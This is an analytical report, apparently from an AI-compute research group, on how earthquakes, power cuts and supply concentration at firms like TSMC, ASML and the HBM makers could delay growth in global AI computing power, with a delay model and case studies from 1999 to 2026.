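# How long semiconductor shocks delay AI compute

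## How AI chips are made and where production is concentrated

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google TPU. Nearly all AI chips depend on a few companies. One Dutch firm builds the machines that print their finest circuits, one Taiwanese firm makes most of the processors and joins them to their memory, and three firms supply the memory itself. Earthquakes, fires and shortages of materials have repeatedly halted parts of the chip industry. If a facility that AI relies on stopped operating, would growth in the world's AI computing power be delayed by days, months or years?

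A facility's size alone does not determine how much a shutdown delays chip supply. Even a short shutdown can ruin months of work on unfinished chips. A long one may matter little if another plant has spare capacity and the affected customers already trust its chips.

### From design to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but own no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Their engineers draw the circuits with specialised software, and three firms hold 74% of the market for it, according to a study of concentration along the AI supply chain (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The work starts long before production. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the contract manufacturer that makes most AI chips, told investors that customers now engage with it at least two to three years in advance, according to a call transcript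 on SemiWiki.

The fab builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating and etch the film to match. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Most AI chips are made at the leading edge, the newest generations of manufacturing, which the industry labels in nanometres (5 nm, 3 nm and now 2 nm). The finest patterns in these generations require EUV lithography, which projects them with extreme ultraviolet light.

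A wafer's cycle time is the time it spends in the fab from first step to last. The average was about 12 weeks, and advanced processes took 14 to 20 weeks, according to 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026). Adding machines does little to shorten an individual wafer's cycle time because the steps must be done in sequence.

A finished wafer holds dozens of bare processor chips, called dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on AI chip components allows one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it up, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory chips into one working AI chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a shared base that carries the wiring between them. The memory chips come in stacks called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which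 feed data to the processor quickly. Memory makers produce HBM on their own wafers while the processor is still in the fab, and packaging cannot begin until the HBM arrives.

Epoch AI assumes that the finished chip is sold about ten weeks after the processor wafer is completed. With a cycle time of 14 to 20 weeks for the wafer, the total from wafer start to sale is 24 to 30 weeks. Trade associations give similar totals for chips in general. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls lead times of up to 26 weeks the norm, in a text reprinted in EMSNow's *Semiconductor Shortage Highlights Need to Strengthen U.S. Chip Manufacturing, Research*. The electronic components association ECIA gives a range from 12 weeks to more than six months.

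The chip then goes onto a board, into a server and into a data centre. A cluster of just over 1,000 Nvidia GPUs for the drug company Eli Lilly took four months to assemble, according to NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*. Marciniak points out that missing switches, optical parts, power equipment or cooling can hold up this last stage even after the chips have arrived. Part of any chip shortage may then add no delay, because the chips would have sat waiting anyway.

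### What a stopped line loses

A fab with a four-month cycle time has about four months of output in progress at any moment, at every stage of completion. The number of wafers in progress is the weekly output multiplied by the cycle time in weeks. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC could reach 180,000 3 nm wafers a month, or about 41,500 a week, early in the fourth quarter. With a cycle time of 14 to 20 weeks, about 580,000 to 830,000 wafers would be in progress across all the plants that run the process.

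If all of those lines stopped for ten days and every wafer survived, TSMC would lose ten days of output, or about 60,000 wafers. If the stoppage also ruined every wafer in progress, TSMC would lose roughly another 600,000 to 840,000, and no finished wafer would leave the fab for a full cycle time after the restart. Real accidents fall between these extremes, and no ordinary accident reaches every plant at once. The number of idle days is still a poor guide to the damage, because scrapping a tenth of the wafers in progress adds 10 to 14 days of lost output.

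A fab stoppage also takes time to affect customers. Finished chips keep coming for about ten weeks because dies that left the fab before the stoppage are already in testing and packaging. A halt in packaging affects customers sooner because it holds up chips that are closer to sale.

### Who makes what

Akimitsu compares the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. HBM scored 4,174 on 2025 shares. More recent figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) give a score of about 3,900, because Samsung has gained on the leader, SK Hynix.

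| Stage | Main suppliers and shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, 5 nm and below | TSMC about 90% | 2024–2025 | Epoch AI |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | 2026 | Akimitsu |
| HBM, by revenue | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

TSMC's share depends on what one counts. Counterpoint Research puts it at 75% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung next at 6%. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, expects 44% for the year under a much broader definition of the industry. Both figures include older generations of chips that go into cars and appliances, so neither describes AI chips well. Epoch AI's figure of 90%, modeled as a range from 85% to 95%, is more relevant, but it is an assumption drawn from analysts' estimates. Akimitsu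 cites the often-repeated figure that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors, which comes from a 2021 source.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It gets the mirrors that guide the light in them from a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, part of the German optics group Zeiss. An interruption at TSMC cuts the flow of chips directly, but one at ASML or Zeiss mainly slows the growth of capacity, because machines already in the fabs keep working if new deliveries stop.

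The ranking of HBM suppliers is changing fast. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). If one of the three HBM makers lost production, the other two would still be producing, regardless of which company leads.

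The table gives market shares by company, but a fire or earthquake may damage only one of a company's plants. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes TSMC bringing up its 2 nm process at plants in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, with a target of five facilities in the first year of mass production. A company with 90% of a market may therefore lose one plant and keep most of its output. The shares in the table are the most that a local accident could remove from supply, and the actual loss would come close to them only if an event affected a whole company or region.

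### Stocks, spare capacity and second sources

Finished chips in a warehouse are the simplest protection against a production stoppage. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Companies record inventory at cost, so it should be compared with the cost of the goods they sell. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion and a gross margin of 75% for that quarter, which implies costs of about $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. At that rate, the inventory equals about 16 weeks of sales. But Epoch AI's breakdown shows that only $8.8 billion of it was finished products, a little under seven weeks' worth. Another $8.8 billion was chips still in production, and $3.8 billion was materials. Some of the finished stock was also not for general sale. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of roughly 700,000 older H200 chips that Nvidia probably intended for Chinese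 customers. Nvidia had also made $95.2 billion of supply commitments, but these would not provide chips from a plant that had stopped production.

AI chip production currently has almost no spare capacity. TSMC's 3 and 5 nm lines ran full in the second quarter of 2026, according to a TrendForce analysis reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Memory is just as tight, and Counterpoint does not expect most of the major new memory fabs to start production until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A fab with spare capacity can make up for lost production by running more wafers later, but wafers lost at a full fab can't be replaced until someone builds new capacity.

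Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm processor wafers. Phones and computers took most of the remaining wafers. If some wafer production lines went down, AI companies could outbid phone makers for what was left, and AI chip output might fall far less than total chip output. They have few other buyers to outbid for packaging or HBM, because AI chips already use nearly all of the supply.

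This reserve is shrinking. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips could take about 86% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027, The Decoder reports. An estimate based on 2025 proportions will therefore understate the damage from losing a fab in 2027. Switching lines from phone chips to AI chips also takes a full cycle time, because a half-made phone processor can't be turned into anything else.

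Second sources, meaning other suppliers of the same part, would help less in an emergency than they appear to. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But engineers lay out a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the physical design. Customers have somewhat more options in packaging. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, and TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes orders spilling over to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to Intel's rival technology, EMIB. If a TSMC packaging plant stopped, customers who had already made that move could turn to those suppliers, but the others would have to start from the beginning. They would also face a continuing shortage, which TrendForce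 expects to ease only slightly by 2027, as I-Connect007 reports.

A new material, machine or plant must pass tests, known as qualification, before chips made with it can be sold. Qualification can delay supply even when every factory is intact. In 2026 SK Hynix, then the largest HBM maker, had problems with the data signals of its newest generation, HBM4, though its factories were undamaged. Customer approval slipped, volume production moved to the third quarter, and the company switched part of its capacity to ordinary memory, according to a TrendForce account that 권 summarises. Samsung could take orders because it had been shipping HBM4 in volume since February, and a second supplier is most useful when it has qualified before a disruption like this.

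When none of these reserves is enough, the remaining option is to build new fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, says that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. Estimates of delays lasting years come from these timelines and apply mainly to the loss of many fabs at once, such as those in Taiwan.

### Outage, recovery time and delay

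News reports on chip accidents usually give the date when production restarted. After a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, Japan, in July 2026, TSMC stopped its plant there and soon resumed production in stages, while staff were still checking wafers and equipment. 권 and 황 (2026), in *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각*, note that a wafer usually takes four to five months to become a finished product, so it takes considerable time to learn whether the share of good chips has fallen. The outage lasts from the shock until production first resumes, while recovery time runs until output returns to its earlier level.

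The delay to AI compute differs from both the outage and the recovery time. It is how much later the compute stock, the total computing power of all AI chips in use, reaches a given size than it would have without the shock. In a hypothetical case, a fab that makes a quarter of the world's AI chips stops for ten days without losing any wafers, and its output then rises linearly back to normal over the next 50 days. The outage is 10 days and the recovery time is 60. The fab loses all of its output for ten days and, on average, half of it for the next 50, which adds up to 35 days of output. Because the fab supplies a quarter of the world's AI chips, the world loses just under nine days of production, and the compute stock runs about nine days late.

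If the same stoppage ruined every wafer in progress, and the cycle time were 14 weeks, the outage would still last 10 days because the machines would restart on the same date. But finished wafers would reappear only after 108 days, output would return to normal after 158, and the delay would be about 33 days. Stocks would shorten both delays, and so would growth in production, because the same number of lost chips equals fewer days of output when output is larger.

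## How lost chip output becomes a delay in computing power

The delay caused by lost AI chip output shrinks with time, because production grows so fast that the chips lost in one bad year make up a small part of the compute stock two or three years later. This assumes that the industry keeps adding capacity while the damaged plants recover. If production were constant, every lost day of world output would put the stock a day behind permanently.

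### The stock and the missing chips

Suppose that the compute stock is S₀ when a shock begins and would otherwise grow at a constant rate g, reaching S₀·e^(gt) after time t. By time T the industry would have added S₀·(e^(gT) − 1). If a shock removes a share f of output until T, and output then returns to its earlier path, the missing compute is

M = f·S₀·(e^(gT) − 1)

The stock at any later time is S₀·e^(gt) − M. With a delay of D, this equals the undisturbed stock at time t − D, so S₀·e^(g(t − D)) = S₀·e^(gt) − M. Solving for D gives

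D = −(1/g)·ln(1 − (M/S₀)·e^(−gt))

Here t is the time since the shock began, and the formula applies once the shock is over. M then stays constant but becomes a shrinking fraction of the growing stock.

With a doubling time of 8 months, g is ln 2 divided by 8, or about 0.087 a month. At that rate, the stock would grow by 15.3% in 50 days. A shock that removes a third of output over that period therefore removes 5.1% of S₀, or 4.4% of what the world would have had on day 50. Making up that difference takes about 16 days of growth, which is the delay. For short shocks, the delay is close to f times T (16.7 days here), and the growth rate hardly affects it.

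If chip output stops completely for 12 months, the computing power of all AI chips in use stays at its starting level, S₀, instead of growing to 2.83 times S₀. At the end of the halt, the world is missing 1.83 times S₀ of compute and is exactly 12 months behind. A year after production restarts, it has 6.2 times S₀ instead of 8 and is 3 months behind. After another year, it has 20.8 times S₀ instead of 22.6 and is about 1 month behind.

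### How fast the stock grows

Recent estimates of growth are lower than earlier ones. In its January 2026 data, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They measured new chips rather than the whole stock, but when sales grow at a steady rate, the stock soon grows at the same rate. Li gives a similar figure of 2.6-fold for compute capacity in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

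Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

The table applies the formula to doubling times of 8 and 9 months. It also includes two halts in which the industry loses some growth in capacity.

| Shock | Doubling time | Delay at the end | A year later | Two years later |
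|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of output lost for 50 days | 8 months | 16 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| A third of output lost for 50 days | 9 months | 16 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| Total halt of 12 months, capacity keeps growing | 8 months | 12 months | 3.0 months | 1.0 month |
| Total halt of 12 months, capacity keeps growing | 9 months | 12 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Total halt of 12 months, six months of capacity growth lost | 9 months | 12 months | 8.1 months | 6.8 months |
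| Total halt of 12 months, all capacity growth lost | Any | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Slower growth makes a delay last longer because new production takes longer to far exceed the missing chips. The delay also depends on how computing power is measured. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year. A year after the restart, a 12-month halt would leave a delay of about six weeks on that measure.

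The formula leaves out chip failures and retirements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes the same simplification because chips last several years and the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With a 9-month doubling time, those two years account for 84% of the stock. If chips last five years, retirements during a 12-month halt remove 1.5% of the stock and add about six days to the delay; if they last three years, the figures are 10% and about six weeks. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer in a shortage. Rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips were still rising in March 2026, when the chips were almost two generations old, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026).

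### Lost output and lost growth of capacity

The delay shrinks only if companies keep building fabs and buying machines while the damaged ones stand idle. If that expansion continues as planned, output returns at the level it would have reached without the shock, and the delay shrinks towards zero. If capacity doesn't grow during the shutdown, output restarts at its old level and grows at the usual rate, so the stock of computing power follows its old path permanently 12 months late. Between these two cases, output restarts at the level it would have reached L months earlier without the shock, and the delay falls from 12 months towards L and stays there.

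If production restarted at the old number of wafers, it would yield more computing power than before, because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled.

TSMC's forecasts give a rough idea of how much growth in computing power comes from more silicon and how much from better chips. In January the company expected its AI business to grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s each year from 2026 to 2030, according to Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, has since said that the rate is rising. If spending on silicon grows about 1.6-fold a year and computing power 2.5-fold, spending accounts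 for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In that case, if fabs stopped for a year and then restarted with their old wafer volume but designs that were a year better, their output of computing power would be about six months behind.

That estimate is probably optimistic. Part of TSMC's revenue growth may come from higher prices, but designers can't keep improving chips indefinitely without manufacturing them. A manufacturer learns to make a new process work by running wafers through it, so a total halt in production would stop that learning. Morgan describes AMD's orders as driving it at 2 nm.

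TSMC's recent history shows how slower investment can limit chip supply years later, even without an accident. Its capital spending rose sharply in 2021, was then roughly flat, and fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off the rush for AI chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* attributes the present shortage to those years of flat and falling spending. Spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. Wei expected the 2026 spending to add almost no output that year, only a little in 2027, and significantly more in 2028 and 2029. A shock that made companies cancel a year of fab construction could likewise cause its largest shortage two or three years later, long after the damaged plant had recovered.

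The compute stock kept growing quickly despite those flat years, partly because chips improved and partly because AI took a rising share of TSMC's wafers. Once AI chips fill the leading-edge lines, that share can't rise any further, so growth will depend more on new fabs, and any delay in building them will slow it more.

The formula assumes that the industry returns to its old path and never builds faster than planned to catch up. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the economy, instead treats the pace of building as a choice. A hypothetical planner decides each year how much to invest in chips, fabs and data centres, in research, and in other capital. The model imposes adjustment costs on compute and on other capital to represent the difficulty of scaling up production quickly.

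In the usual textbook form, an adjustment cost rises with the square of the pace of expansion, so fitting two years of expansion into one doubles the total surcharge. After a shock, scarcer compute would give the planner a reason to invest more, but the surcharge would spread the rebuilding over several years. Low adjustment costs would make delays shorter than the formula predicts. Very high costs would leave output below its old path and make part of the delay lasting. *GATE* lets users set the size of these costs, so it does not settle which case is more realistic. Its baseline planner also foresees the future perfectly, whereas Wei has to commit billions without knowing whether demand will last. He told investors that a careless decision would be "a big disaster" for TSMC.

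### Taking wafers from other buyers

So far f has been the share of AI chip output that a shock removes. A shock to wafer production may reduce AI chip output by less, because AI buyers can take wafers that would have gone into phones and computers. For such a shock, let f be the share lost of interchangeable capacity, meaning the lines that can make either kind of chip, and let a be AI's share of that capacity before the shock. If AI buyers get first claim on the surviving capacity, AI chip output can hold as long as 1 − f is at least a. If 1 − f is less than a, they lose a share 1 − (1 − f)/a of their chips.

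In a SemiAnalysis forecast, Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026, counting the processors and networking chips that work alongside AI chips, and at 86% in 2027. The share jumped from 2025, when most AI chips used older processes, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved their main products to 3 nm at about the same time.

| Interchangeable wafer capacity lost | AI chips lost at a 60% share (2026) | AI chips lost at an 86% share (2027) |
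|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
| 33% | None | 22% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% |
| 75% | 58% | 71% |

AI buyers with first claim on wafers could in principle make up for the loss of up to 40% of this capacity in 2026, but only 14% in 2027. Losing a third of capacity for 50 days in 2027 would put the compute stock about 11 days behind, compared with 16 days if AI buyers could not take wafers from other buyers. Reallocating wafers helps little after a very large loss in either year.

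Timing also limits the benefit, because switched lines take a full cycle time to deliver wafers. In a 50-day outage, the damaged lines are running again before the reallocated wafers arrive, so the compute stock still falls behind at first, and the extra chips make up the loss some months later. In a longer outage, they arrive in time to prevent part of the shortage.

Chiam and colleagues report that during the 2026 shortage, TSMC was giving AI buyers clear priority over makers of consumer electronics. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so they sell for more, and they have driven most of TSMC's recent growth. AI companies have also made commitments several years ahead, while the phone market is barely growing.

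But AI's share at 3 nm has risen partly because phone makers had already planned to move some products to 2 nm, not only because AI buyers outbid them. More expensive memory was also raising phone prices, and the resulting fall in demand would free wafers without any bidding. TSMC also chooses among its customers rather than auctioning wafers to the highest bidder. Morgan reports that customers want to lock in capacity, and a phone maker with a firm agreement might not give up its wafers in an emergency.

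Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for phones in 2026 to AI chips would yield about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Moving 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs, if there were enough memory and packaging capacity for them.

### How much slack the 2026 shortage leaves

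Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. The company was moving some process steps to other fabs to produce more wafers, and Morgan reports that it was also converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm. It could not install more machines because it was short of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area that a fab needs. Chiam and colleagues thought TSMC would be unable to meet all demand for two years, so a customer who needed more wafers would have to get them from another customer.

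Customers do exaggerate their needs when supply is tight. Wei said of their forecasts that "all the truths together is not a truth". But there is other evidence of strong demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. The estimate is very uncertain. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could probably have met demand for short requests, but perhaps not for the long ones typical of AI agents. If demand keeps growing that much faster than supply, idle chips in data centres will not make up for lost chip output for long.

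Whether a lost wafer reduces AI chip output also depends on which component is scarcest, because the smallest supply among processors, HBM and packaging limits output. If there are enough processors for 100 chips but only enough HBM for 90, losing a tenth of the processors doesn't reduce output, while losing a tenth of the HBM reduces it by nine chips.

The main constraint on AI chip production has changed quickly. In March 2026, Somala found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that packaging and HBM, rather than processor dies, had limited production in 2025. The same month, Chiam and colleagues judged that 3 nm wafers had become the main constraint and that packaging was easing. By October, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, again treated HBM as the bottleneck. TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it expects to have, so a large surplus at one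 stage is unlikely to last. It is safer to assume that a sizeable loss at any stage would reduce the supply of AI chips.

HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, so a is close to 1 unless memory makers convert lines that make ordinary memory, of which there are many. Chiam and colleagues' figures for 2026 imply that HBM was about 9% of memory demand in bits. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so it would take roughly a quarter of the wafers.

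Switching wafers from ordinary memory to HBM yields far fewer bits. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of consumer devices fell by 25%, the freed memory would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. The same wafers would make only 20 to 27% of a year's HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected sales to fall by only 10 to 15%, and thought that memory makers had already planned for this.

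Price may not lead makers to switch those wafers to HBM either. The profit margin on ordinary memory had risen close to the margin on contracted HBM, and in some cases above it, so makers no longer had their usual reason to switch. Some of the demand for ordinary memory also comes from AI. Nvidia's newest servers carry 1,536 GB of it for each main processor, three times as much as the previous generation. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect that AI buyers will have to pay more than current contract prices for extra HBM, and that this will become clearer in the negotiations for 2027.

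## Earthquakes, power cuts and contamination

TSMC has usually needed three to ten days to get its fabs running normally after earthquakes that left its buildings and machines largely intact. Other companies have needed a month or more after power cuts and storms. These events also ruin wafers in progress, which adds to the production lost while fabs are idle.

### Restarting an intact fab

TSMC's press releases after the magnitude 7.6 earthquake of 21 September 1999 give the most detailed public account of a restart. TSMC (1999) reported that its buildings, air systems and water and power lines withstood the shaking, and that standby power let staff shut the machines down in an orderly way. But the fabs needed full power to make chips, and the Hsinchu science park had lost its supply.

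By the third day TSMC had about a quarter of its normal power, which it used to run the exhausts, some of the air conditioning and part of the water purification plant. Staff also switched power from machine to machine to begin checking the equipment and the unfinished wafers. A day later all the air conditioning was working, technicians were checking the gas lines, and engineers from the machine makers were arriving to help with repairs, according to TSMC.

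Once the utilities work, engineers have to inspect and recalibrate the machines before releasing them for production. This can take longer than all the earlier recovery steps. After a later earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, TSMC declared its building safe the same day but took several more days to work out how the shaking had affected the equipment.

Meanwhile, staff decide which wafers in progress can continue and which they must scrap. In 1999, UMC, another Taiwanese contract chipmaker, expected to scrap less than 10% of its wafers in progress (UMC, 1999). Even a small percentage matters, because a fab has months of output in progress.

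The last step is a return to normal yield, the share of good chips on each wafer. A semiconductor professor quoted by 권 and 황 considers this more important than the restart date, since a restarted machine can still produce more faulty chips than before. Companies rarely publish yields, so most of the recovery times below are for machines or production volumes.

### Taiwan's earthquakes, 1999 to 2025

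A week after the 1999 earthquake, TSMC had released 90% of its equipment for production. It estimated that it would scrap 28,000 wafers and lose 2.8 billion New Taiwan dollars in sales. After ten days, according to TSMC, it had released 95% of the equipment, and its fabs were completing more than 90% of the normal number of process steps. The company still shipped a record number of wafers that quarter.

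The scrapped wafers were worth roughly NT$1.1 billion at the quarter's average price of about NT$38,000 a wafer. Most of the lost sales therefore came from days without production, which is unusual among the earthquakes that have hit TSMC and was due to the long power cut.

UMC had 90% of its machines running after six days, according to UMC's *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999), and regained its earlier productivity after 11 days. It told the Taipei Times (1999) that it would have recovered sooner without the power cut. UMC estimated that it lost 25% of September's sales and 12.5% of October's, together about 11 days of sales. If 90% of the machines were back after six days, idle time explains only a little over half of that loss. Scrapped wafers probably account for much of the rest.

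The magnitude 6.4 earthquake of 6 February 2016 did less damage to the power supply but delayed customers for longer. On the first day, TSMC (2016) estimated that more than 95% of its machines in Tainan would be back to normal within two to three days, and that the earthquake would affect no more than 1% of the quarter's wafer shipments. Eleven days later, TSMC reported more damage to wafers in progress and a slower equipment recovery than it had first estimated. It expected deliveries to be 10 to 50 days late from the worst-affected plant, Fab 14A, and 5 to 20 days late from the older Fab 6. The delay at neighbouring Fab 14B was negligible.

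TSMC gave its final count in April. It had postponed delivery of about 90,000 wafers, worth NT$7 billion, from the first quarter to the second (*Q1 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2016). It shipped 2.06 million wafers in the first quarter, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2016), so the postponed wafers were a little over 4% of what it would otherwise have shipped, about four times the first estimate.

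A contract chipmaker has reason to sound reassuring on the first day, because worried customers may order from a rival. But early estimates have also been too gloomy. In 1999 a press report quoted TSMC's president, F.C. Tseng, as expecting a much larger and longer disruption. TSMC replied that Tseng had been describing a worst case in which full power did not return in time, and the quick recovery supported this. UMC also found less damage in 1999 than it had first estimated. First statements are unreliable in both directions, and figures given to investors a few months later are better evidence.

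TSMC recovered most of the income it lost to the 2016 earthquake. Operating income fell by NT$7 billion in the first quarter, rose by NT$5 billion in the second when the late wafers shipped, and ended the year NT$2 billion lower. It could catch up partly because some of its machines had been idle. Its finance chief, Lora Ho, cited both the earthquake and lower use of capacity as reasons for the first quarter's weaker margin. In 2026, with TSMC's 3 nm lines full, making up the same number of delayed wafers would have displaced other orders, and the backlog would have lasted until new capacity opened.

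On 3 April 2024 a stronger earthquake, of magnitude 7.2, struck off Taiwan's east coast, across the island from TSMC's fabs in the west. More than 70% of the machines had recovered within 10 hours and all had by the end of the third day, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The fabs kept their power, and the EUV machines were undamaged. Manufacturing Dive reports that some lines in areas with stronger shaking needed extra calibration time before returning to fully automated production.

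If the share of working machines rose steadily between those points, the idle time added up to about 16 hours of output. TSMC also scrapped wafers but did not say how many. It expected to make up most of the lost production in the same quarter. Its loss after insurance was about NT$3 billion, or $92 million, according to DIGITIMES. This lowered its profit margin by half a percentage point, which the company attributed mainly to scrapped wafers and lost materials.

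The next large earthquake had a magnitude of only 6.4 but cost more. It hit Chiayi, in the south-west, on 21 January 2025, and aftershocks continued through the Lunar New Year holiday. TSMC resumed normal production within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). Analysts cited in Kuo and Li's *Southern Taiwan Earthquake Disrupts Semiconductor Production* had expected a loss of at least half a day's output. TSMC (2025) put the loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion. It moved its first-quarter revenue forecast towards the lower end of its $25 billion to $25.8 billion range but left its full-year forecast unchanged.

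TSMC again gave no count of scrapped wafers. Taiwan's Liberty Times, as summarised by TrendForce, cited supplier estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 damaged wafers in Fab 18, which makes leading-edge chips, and more than 30,000 in the older Fab 14. These estimates are anonymous and were made before TSMC had finished its own assessment, so they show only the rough scale of the damage. The Fab 18 estimate equals four to five days of production at the 3 nm output TSMC was expected to reach in late 2026. Even if all of those wafers had been meant for AI chips, the loss would have delayed growth in the compute stock by less than a week.

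### Kumamoto, July 2026

The magnitude 7.1 earthquake of 28 July 2026 shook TSMC's first fab in Japan, in Kikuyo, Kumamoto prefecture. The fab makes chips with older processes, from 12 to 28 nm, so the earthquake had little direct effect on AI chips, but it is a useful recent test of how quickly a new TSMC fab can restart. The fab recorded 5+ on Japan's scale of local shaking, according to Chen (2026), in *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*. At that level, people struggle to stand without holding on to something. Two nearby towns recorded 7, the top of the scale.

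TSMC evacuated the site, checked the building and announced the same evening that operations were gradually coming back, as TVBS's *熊本強震！台積電：JASM逐步回線 部分建廠工程暫停* (2026) reported. Some news reports took this to mean that chip production had resumed. The next day, TSMC said that the machines would need time for adjustment and calibration after the strong shaking, and that it had sent resources to support the fab, according to 中央社's *台積電：熊本廠需調整校正已調派支援 全面檢視地震影響* (2026). Two days after the earthquake, Taiwan's economy minister still described production as suspended, in 中央社's *熊本地震 經長：台積電JASM一廠暫停進行設備檢查* (2026).

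On 3 August TSMC announced that the fab had returned to normal production (김, *日 강진에 멈춘 TSMC 구마모토 1공장, 생산 정상화…반도체 공장 속속 재개*, 2026). The outage therefore lasted between two and six days, and the recovery time was six days. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) expected only a limited effect on the company's third-quarter revenue. If a wafer takes four to five months to become a finished product, the first chips started after the restart would not be ready until December or January, when any lasting loss of yield would show up.

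Other plants in the prefecture restarted at different times, according to 凤凰网's *日本熊本地震后 当地半导体厂正陆续恢复生产* (2026). Renesas, which makes chips for cars, began reopening one plant the day after the earthquake but did not plan to restart another, in Kumamoto city, until 5 August. Mitsubishi Electric switched on the machines at its two plants after two days. Tokyo Electron, which makes machines for chip fabs, found no major damage and planned to resume production on 3 August.

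Sony, which makes image sensors in the same town as TSMC's fab, began a staged restart on 4 August and expected to reach its earlier level by mid-August, according to Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026). That implies a recovery time of two to three weeks, compared with six days for TSMC's fab. Outages from this one earthquake lasted from one day to about eight, so one company's restart date is weak evidence for another's, even in the same town.

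The next earthquake in Kumamoto could affect AI more than the last one did. 권 and 황 report that TSMC is building a second fab beside the first and plans to make 3 nm chips there from 2028. Construction resumed the day after the last earthquake.

### Power cuts and bad materials

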